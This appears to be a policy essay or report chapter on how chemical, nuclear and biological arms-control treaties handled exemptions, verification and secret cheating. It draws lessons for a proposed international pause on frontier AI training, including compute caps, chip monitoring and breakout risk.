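The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also judges toxic chemicals first by their purpose. It permits them for medicine, industry, research and protection against chemical weapons, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. It adds numerical limits for the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full rules.

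A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes combined, and may acquire at most one tonne in a year. The eight states that have declared chemical weapons together once held more than 72,000 tonnes, so the limit is far below a military stockpile. A tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people.

A state that makes these chemicals must do so mainly at a single small-scale facility. The annex limits the facility's equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. One additional site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything, but this exemption does not cover protective work. Defense laboratories therefore have less freedom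 than universities under the annex, whereas they have more under the EU's AI Act.

The state must describe a new facility in detail at least 180 days before it opens. At least 90 days before each year begins, it must forecast what the facility will make and why. After the year ends, it reports what the facility made, used and stored. It may transfer the chemicals only to other members, after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the small-scale facility, they check the declared quantities against the one-tonne limit. At the additional sites, they also check that the amounts are consistent with the declared purpose. Inspectors still have to judge purpose, but they can compare the forecast with the production record and the stored chemicals.

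Governments have mostly accepted this. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the treaty, counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states at the end of 2024. Its inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39 percent, compared with 3 percent of the inspectable sites in the largest category of ordinary chemical plants. The OPCW (2024) reported that 21 of the 24 states sent their forecasts for 2025 on time.

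Britain's facility is inside a military laboratory at Porton Down. Inspectors went there in 2025 and have carried out 23 Schedule 1 inspections in the country since 1997, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain also reports to the OPCW each year on its program for defense against chemical weapons.

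All of this applies to declared facilities. A member that suspects another of hiding a facility can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, but no member had requested one by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

### The law-enforcement exception

The one-tonne cap covers only Schedule 1 chemicals. For many other toxic chemicals, the convention's only test is whether they are intended for a permitted purpose. One such purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control," for which the convention sets no tonnage limit.

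In October 2002, armed attackers took hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka Theater. Russian special forces ended the siege by releasing into the building a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. Quinn (2022), in *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, puts the deaths from the chemical at 125. The US State Department reports that 129 hostages died. Doctors use some such chemicals safely as anesthetics, but nobody can control the dose each person breathes from the air of a crowded hall.

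Countries can also use an exception for law enforcement to hide military work. The State Department had long suspected some countries of doing this to conceal offensive work on such chemicals, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. In December 2021 the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using them as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes." China and Russia voted against the decision.

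The decision is narrower than the State Department suggested when it said the vote effectively ended the exemption. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) leaves police free to use ordinary tear gas, and it doesn't address other ways of delivering the chemicals or other permitted purposes. The Red Cross wanted it to go further. The members took nineteen years after the siege to agree on this much, but they had a conference that could narrow an exception by majority vote, over the objections of two major powers. The biological convention had no comparable body where members could take the dispute over Clear Vision.

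### Exceptions for particular laboratories and projects

A ban can also specify who may continue the research. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially kept the virus. Other countries destroyed their samples or handed them over. A WHO committee reviews the two laboratories' research proposals, and WHO teams inspect both sites.

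The arrangement was supposed to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for the remaining virus to be destroyed in June 1999. In 1999 it let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new end date. Later assemblies have put off the decision again. Each time, supporters of keeping the virus could point to unfinished work on vaccines, drugs or tests. Some of that work has been useful, but there will always be more drugs to test, and the two countries with the virus have had little reason to declare the research complete.

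On October 17, 2014, the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause covered only federal money, and the government merely encouraged researchers who already had grants to stop. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security."

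The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, at first identified 18 affected projects, according to the US health department, HHS. The final number was 21. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then the NIH director, said 10 of these, on influenza or MERS, received exceptions over the following years. Nearly half the paused projects were therefore exempted while the pause was still in force. Officials may have had good reasons in every case, since MERS was killing people at the time, but the agency that had chosen to fund the projects also decided which of them were urgent. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual proposals.

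### What a clause for defensive AI research would need

Under an AI pause, a defense ministry could ask to build a frontier model, arguing that it cannot protect the country's networks against a hostile one without a similar model to study. Project Jefferson rested on the same reasoning. A clause copied from the Biological Weapons Convention would, like the EU's wording, set no limit on the model's size. The government's own lawyers would judge whether the purpose was defensive, and the American precedent suggests that they would approve.

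A clause on the chemical model would still allow some of this work, but under rules that outsiders could check.

| Rule for Schedule 1 chemicals | Equivalent for defensive AI research |
|---|---|
| One tonne per state for all permitted purposes | A yearly compute limit per state for all exempt training |
| A single small-scale facility with limits on equipment | One declared facility with a fixed number of chips |
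| A forecast before each year and a report after it | A list of planned training runs, and later a record of the completed ones |
| Inspections and monitoring instruments | The same, including at military sites |
| Transfers only to other members and with notice | No copies of a model outside the facility without the verifiers' consent |

The limits on compute and chips can support each other. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty allowed each state 10^25 FLOP a year for defensive research, about 320 H100s would be enough. Inspectors who found 5,000 chips at the site would know something was wrong without having to judge intentions.

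A cap on quantity limits the harm nerve agent can do, because turning a kilogram into a tonne requires a factory. A trained AI model, however, can be copied onto any suitable computer in minutes, much as a microbe multiplies from a tiny sample, so a small defensive program could supply a whole army with a forbidden model. The clause would therefore need a ceiling on each training run as well as on the yearly total, and a strict rule against taking models out of the facility.

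The compute limit would also have to fall as training methods improve. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limit can stay fixed because a tonne of nerve agent is no deadlier today than it was when the treaty took effect in 1997.

Some activities, such as building superintelligence in order to study it, may be too dangerous to permit for any purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on weapons seems to work this way, but it relies on the word "designed," which the CIA's lawyers read as allowing a replica bomb. An AI treaty would do better to state that its ban on such activities applies regardless of purpose.

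The other exceptions suggest that a defense ministry should not be allowed to approve its own projects, which the funding agencies in effect did during the gain-of-function pause. They also suggest that an exception should expire on a fixed date unless a large majority of members votes to renew it. The smallpox case suggests that even an expiry date might fail, because states that want to keep something can usually find a new reason and enough votes.

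Finally, secrecy should not excuse a state from declaring the work. The United States omitted three classified projects from its biological declarations with few diplomatic consequences, but the chemical treaty requires military laboratories to declare their production of Schedule 1 chemicals, as other producers must. An AI clause with the chemical treaty's rule would let a ministry keep many details of a project from the public, but would bar it from carrying out any project whose existence it considered too secret to declare.

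## Nuclear agreements that left the leading powers' programs in place

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same one-tonne limit for every member, but nuclear agreements have seldom treated their members so equally. Most of the governments that drafted them already had weapons programs, and they chose terms that let those programs continue. Some agreements gave the drafters a separate legal status. Others banned only one way of testing a bomb, or suspended testing without settling which research could continue.

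### Who would disarm first under the Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. Only the authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives, and no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Once the plan was fully in effect, no country could legally have a military nuclear program.

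The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that governments first agree on a control system, put it "into effective operation" and set punishments for violators. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over everything it knew about producing atomic energy. It tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll seventeen days after the speech. Surveying the world's uranium was to be one of the authority's earliest tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors while American factories were still making bombs.

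The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within a week by proposing the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, cabled home that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. In October, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device for maintaining the American monopoly. The Americans answered that the Soviet proposals did not provide for international control. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers admitted privately that this omission made the Soviet position look weak, and Molotov then added a call for inspection bodies.

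Each side had a reasonable complaint about the other's sequence, but documents from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that a better sequence would not have saved the talks. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the plan. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from these years that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The Baruch Plan failed because it lacked the support of the only other country close to having a bomb.

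The order of steps would be less of a problem for a pause on AI training, since the United States and China could stop large training runs on the same day and build the inspection system afterwards. But stopping together would preserve any lead one side has. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American laboratories would keep their better models. A Chinese diplomat could make almost the same complaint Molotov made in 1946, though it would be weaker because China has strong models of its own, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb.

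### Two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made the inequality permanent. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this definition, and no other country can ever do so. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone, while all other members promise not to make or acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

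In return, Article VI commits all members "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical limits and assigns no one to check compliance. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion, but the opinion was not binding. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 10,000 warheads in the late 1960s to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The world total has since fallen from around 70,000 to around 12,000, largely because the Cold War ended. All five states are modernizing their remaining arsenals.

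The five nuclear-weapon states admit some inspectors voluntarily. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against American competitors. President Johnson therefore offered in 1967 to open American nuclear sites as well, except those with "direct national security significance." The other four states later made their own offers. Under these voluntary agreements, each government lists the facilities that the IAEA may visit and can remove them from the list, and the agency inspects only a few of them. The visits reassure commercial competitors but were never meant to limit the weapons programs.

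An AI agreement could easily end up with the same arrangement. The United States and China might each offer their commercial data centers for inspection but exclude the ones their militaries use. This would look reciprocal while leaving both military programs unchecked.

Members without nuclear weapons have become less patient with the bargain, but that is not the only reason it is in trouble. The NPT's review conference ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main obstacle, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities by the United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Israel, which has never joined it.

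### Submarine fuel outside inspection

States without nuclear weapons can also use a military exclusion. The NPT bars them from building nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering submarines. Navies don't want inspectors near their reactors. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it in a permitted military activity.

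The state must tell the agency before it withdraws the material and promise not to use the material in a weapon. The two then agree on how long, or under what circumstances, the material will stay outside inspection. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and inspections resume when it returns to peaceful use. The agency consents only to the timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity, and it may not demand classified knowledge of the reactor.

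For fifty years no state used the exclusion, although Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s. Brazil and Australia are now the first to try to use it. Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States, and it opened talks with the IAEA on a paragraph 14 arrangement in 2023. The reactors will arrive sealed, with weapon-grade uranium inside. Outside analysts estimate that each submarine will carry around 200 kilograms of fuel, while the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope as enough for a possible bomb. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, so to misuse the material it would have to cut open a reactor and build a secret chemical plant.

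Brazil opened its talks with the IAEA in 2022. Its case is harder than Australia's in one respect, because it is building its own submarine and enriches its own uranium. The fuel will be far below weapon grade, but Brazil's plants could enrich it further. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel instead of simply withdrawing the fuel from safeguards, so inspectors may keep more access than in Australia. Whatever the IAEA accepts in either case will be the precedent for the next country that asks, which others may trust less.

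The equivalent for AI would be a clause that let an army withdraw chips from monitoring for a permitted use, such as running an old model on a classified network. This would be more dangerous than paragraph 14 because turning submarine fuel into a bomb takes months of conspicuous work, while a cluster can switch from running models to training one on the same day. A submarine that stops running can also reveal that fuel is missing from its sealed reactor, whereas diverted computing time leaves no such trace unless someone is measuring it. If negotiators included the clause at all, they would need to limit how many chips an army could withdraw and how tightly it could connect them.

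### Testing underground and testing by computer

The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three governments had wanted a complete ban, at least officially, but could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. To win over his generals and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests.

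The promise was kept on both sides of the Cold War, as the usual published counts show.

| | Tests before the 1963 treaty | Tests after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 330 | about 700 |
| Soviet Union | about 220 | about 495 |

The two countries together tested more than twice as often after the ban as before it. Hall (2026) explains in *30 years later* that they wanted to keep developing new weapons. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

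The treaty still worked as a health measure. Protesters had objected to radioactive fallout from open-air explosions, and moving the tests underground removed most of it. A ban on one method can succeed when the method itself does the harm. The danger that worries advocates of an AI pause comes from the finished model, however it was made. A cap that covered only large training runs would push armies toward longer reasoning at the time of use, repeated fine-tuning and more efficient training methods, much as the 1963 treaty pushed bomb designers to test underground. Scher and colleagues' unpopular ban on efficiency research is an attempt to prevent this.

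The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It does not prohibit designing weapons, simulating them on supercomputers, or conducting subcritical experiments, in which high explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has carried out more than thirty subcritical experiments in Nevada since 1997. India blocked consensus on the text in Geneva, partly because it thought the established powers could go on improving their weapons in these ways.

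India had a point about who benefits from a test ban. Simulations have to be checked against real results, and the United States has data from more tests than all other countries combined. *Experts* (Losey 2025) reports warnings from specialists that a return to full American testing would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up, which implies that the ban protects the American lead. A halt on AI training would have some of this effect, because a laboratory with records of hundreds of past training runs can predict from small experiments what a larger run would produce, while a newcomer has to guess. But computer models mainly help weapon designers maintain bombs they have already tested, whereas small AI experiments can lead to new training methods that a state could use as soon as the pause ended.

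### The accusations of low-yield testing

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It has 188 signatures, but it must be ratified by all 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that the United States had had more than two decades to ratify. North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998.

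In October 2025, President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The reason became clearer in February 2026, when the State Department official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), DiNanno also repeated an older charge that Russia had carried out supercritical experiments, tiny tests in which a chain reaction briefly sustains itself. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that China and Russia deny testing.

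The physical evidence on China is thin. The treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO (2026), recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not tell what caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

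DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in hard rock like that at China's test site might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. According to the study, a tester would struggle to predict how well the muffling would work and would gain only modest benefits. Explosions below 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield designs, while somewhat larger ones could help improve more advanced weapons.

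An inspection team could once have looked for radioactive traces at the site. The treaty provides for such inspections only after it enters into force, and the United States is one of the countries preventing that. In 2025, it cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty. The United States has looked for other remedies. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency in charge of American warheads, set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recalls that experts outside government proposed such measures in 2005, and that some states dismissed them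 as premature.

The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by letting inspections begin between the United States and China as soon as both had joined, without waiting for dozens of other countries to ratify. They would also need to expect disputes about work just above the threshold, where a cheater gains little and the evidence is ambiguous. If an accusation that nobody can check gives the accuser a reason to resume work, a minor or imagined violation could end the pause.

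### Secret experiments and preparations, 1958–1961

The United States stopped nuclear testing on October 31, 1958, while it negotiated with Britain and the Soviet Union over a permanent ban. The Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in November. The moratorium consisted of separate public promises, with no signed agreement and no definition of a nuclear test.

In June 1959, two designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found a possible fault in warheads already in service. If an accident such as a plane crash set off the high explosive at one point, some warheads might produce a nuclear explosion. Four weapon systems were in doubt. Normally the laboratory would have tested them. Instead, according to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the scientists replaced most of the uranium or plutonium in the explosive parts of a weapon, so that too little remained for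 a nuclear explosion. They fired the assembly underground, then fired again with a little more nuclear material each time, stopping once they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction.

The laboratory's director insisted that President Eisenhower know exactly what he was approving. Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. The government ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test." The first took place on January 12, 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, at depths of 50 to 100 feet, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. In the early series, most released the energy of about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive or less. The largest, in June 1961, released that of four-tenths of a pound. The monitoring network's present threshold of 500 tonnes is more than two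 million times higher. Hardly anyone outside the program knew of the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976.

The 35 experiments probably did not break the American promise to suspend weapons tests. Eisenhower had announced two weeks before the first one that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, and none was an explosion in any ordinary sense. But the government decided in secret what its undefined promise allowed, and it had an announcement ready in case the story came out, which suggests that it expected others to object. The few experiments that became slightly supercritical would violate the 1996 treaty as the United States now interprets it, and they resemble what Washington accuses Russia of doing.

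Thorn and Westervelt worked at Los Alamos and thought test bans were risky, so they had reason to stress the experiments' benefits, but their best example is persuasive. After the experiments, the laboratory modified one of the weapons, and in 1966 a bomber carrying the new version crashed at Palomares in Spain. The high explosive went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. They estimated that one would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the modification. They also mention that the experiments kept together a team that could quickly return to full testing, which is a more questionable benefit.

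The Soviet Union used the same period to prepare for tests that the moratorium explicitly forbade. Andrei Sakharov, one of its leading bomb designers, later recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that fall. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev overruled him. The government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on September 1. By early November it had carried out more than fifty further tests, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union but managed only about ten tests by the end of the year. Much of the Los Alamos testing staff had moved to other work less than a year into the moratorium.

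Preparing the tests broke no promise, because no government had promised not to prepare. Carrying them out broke the Soviet government's pledge of August 1959 not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. It could point to France, an American ally that had tested four bombs in the Sahara since February 1960, but this was a thin pretext because France had never joined the moratorium. The Soviet tests violated no treaty, and Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959, provided that it announced this first.

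Both kinds of conduct are likely under an AI pause. A defense laboratory might find that a model already in use behaves dangerously and sincerely ask to run forbidden experiments to fix it. The parties should agree beforehand how large such experiments may be, and should be required to report them to each other. A limit based on what laboratories would like may far exceed what they have needed. In the 1970s, American officials preparing for test-ban talks settled on an allowance of 100 pounds of TNT equivalent, 250 times the largest release at Los Alamos.

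Preparation is the larger problem. During a pause, a state could collect data, write training code and keep a team together, then leave the agreement and start training at once. This rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability is called breakout. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s would need less than two weeks to perform 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times their limit on a training run. Khrushchev's scientists had about seven weeks' warning, and they still had to build the bombs. A treaty can require notice before withdrawal, but the notice would be of little use without restrictions on the chips themselves.

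### Whether unequal terms could work for AI

Defenders of the NPT can point to a good record. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of the four that the treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991. American security guarantees and the difficulty of making plutonium or enriched uranium also deserve much of the credit, and historians disagree about how to divide it. But the treaty gave governments a way to give up the bomb while checking that their neighbors had done the same.

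Without an exemption for the five nuclear powers, there would probably have been no treaty. Baruch's plan would eventually have bound every country by the same rules, and Stalin did not want it. By 1968 none of the five would have given up its arsenal in return for a promise, so a government that insisted on equal terms would have ended up with more nuclear-armed neighbors. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), applies the same reasoning to AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

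How far this defense applies to AI depends on the agreement's purpose. An unequal agreement could do much to keep powerful hacking tools or assistance with biological weapons from reaching more governments and armed groups. Each additional holder adds to the danger, as with nuclear weapons, so stopping a tenth helps even if nine remain. The number of holders matters much less if the purpose is to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence that its makers cannot control. An NPT for AI would exempt American and Chinese military laboratories, and a single uncontrollable system in one of them would defeat that purpose.

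Scher and colleagues' draft is unequal in a different way. The United States and China would have vetoes and keep their existing models, but neither could train better ones. The NPT put no such limit on the five nuclear-weapon states, which went on producing warheads for decades. A comparable nuclear treaty would have let each country keep the bombs it had in 1968 but closed every bomb factory, including the American and Soviet ones.

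## Secret weapons programs run by treaty members

The nuclear powers mostly kept their programs by negotiating terms that allowed them. A government can also accept a complete ban and break it in secret. In the largest known case, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program while it was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty's official records.

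### How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons program dated from 1928. By the late 1960s it was achieving little, and the military considered closing it. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The convention took effect in March 1975, which made the whole offensive program illegal. The Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

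Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Russia's official archives on the subject are closed, so they relied heavily on interviews with scientists who had worked in the program.

Civilian science contributed a lot to the expansion. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo and wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet laboratories were far behind. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Nearly all the weapons scientists interviewed for the book considered him the most influential person in winning that support. An AI pause would put many researchers in a similar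 position, since an army might be the only sponsor still willing to fund their work.

Much of the new research went to Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1973 as an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organization. Together with the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight were standby plants that together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. In PBS's *Plague War*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson points out that the convention bans producing and stockpiling biological weapons but not building factories for them.

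Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the program's total staff at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. That includes 40,000 people in Biopreparat, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists gives a lower estimate of 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in Defense Ministry laboratories.

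Few of these people officially knew what the work was for. Slides about the 2012 book, published by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, describe cover stories called legends. Most employees were told that their institute did civilian work, though only about 15 percent of its work was civilian. Others were told that it was developing defenses against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance were told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virology institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance. Many others must have guessed the purpose. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand it.

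### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that people from the program later said maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died. The KGB confiscated the hospital records, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

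Western newspapers had been reporting suspicions about Soviet germ weapons since 1975, and in October 1979 a Russian émigré paper in Frankfurt published the first brief account of an accident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) concluded that a military site was the source of the outbreak and had held more of the disease agent than peaceful purposes could justify. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were probably involved, but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

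Many scientists outside government were unconvinced. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge did not hold up. Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the Sverdlovsk evidence, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that it supported the Soviet explanation.

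Meselson changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team did not have the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. From these, the team determined where 66 of the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow zone that ran about four kilometers from Compound 19 to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five of the patients were reservists who had started a course at a neighboring army base on April 2. The wind blew along the line that day, but on no other day between then and the first illnesses.

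This proved that the spores had come from the military site, but not what the site was doing with them. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive research could explain, while American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. Even after fifteen years, the physical evidence from the fatal accident could not by itself prove a violation.

### Two defectors and the visits that stalled

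Much better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers on what followed. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict everything the government had said, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on May 14.

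Western leaders and their officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and the foreign minister as many as fifteen times over the next fourteen months. Gorbachev knew about the program and denied it, but he was also poorly informed about it. According to the CISSM slides, only four people, including Gorbachev, supposedly knew everything, and one of the other three sent him a partly false memorandum about the program. A head of government who signed an AI treaty in good faith might likewise not know what AI systems the army was training.

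British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), a chapter of the *Verification Yearbook*. He writes that the long negotiations beforehand gave the hosts time to clean up, which they used. At one institute, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Vector, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

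The Soviet Union dissolved that December. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992, he told President George H. W. Bush privately that the American accusations were true, and in May he admitted it publicly. In September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on visits to civilian sites, with military sites to follow. Alibek, who had worked for the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, defected that fall and confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors.

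The visitors saw four more sites in October 1993 and January 1994, one of them for the second time. They found aerosol test chambers and large production lines in hardened buildings, but no definitive proof. Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return, and wanted rules and definitions agreed before anyone entered a military laboratory. Pfizer, the American drug company, resisted the Russian visits so strongly that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thinks the industry's anger contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject an inspection protocol for the convention. The process ended in 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington never answered. The three main military laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia has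 since returned to denying that an offensive program ever existed.

### Soviet beliefs about American cheating

KGB officers regularly told the weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons. It is less clear whether Soviet leaders believed this. Zilinskas thinks the intelligence chiefs had access to reports showing that the American program had ended, but did not necessarily pass them on.

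American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports, including a claim that the United States was continuing its program in secret. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the 2012 history suggests that the false reports may have led the Soviet Union to make much more anthrax. But Leitenberg doubts that the deception influenced the decision to violate the treaty, because the Central Committee papers never mention it and none of the officials interviewed had heard of it. The papers are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, since they date from 1986 to 1992.

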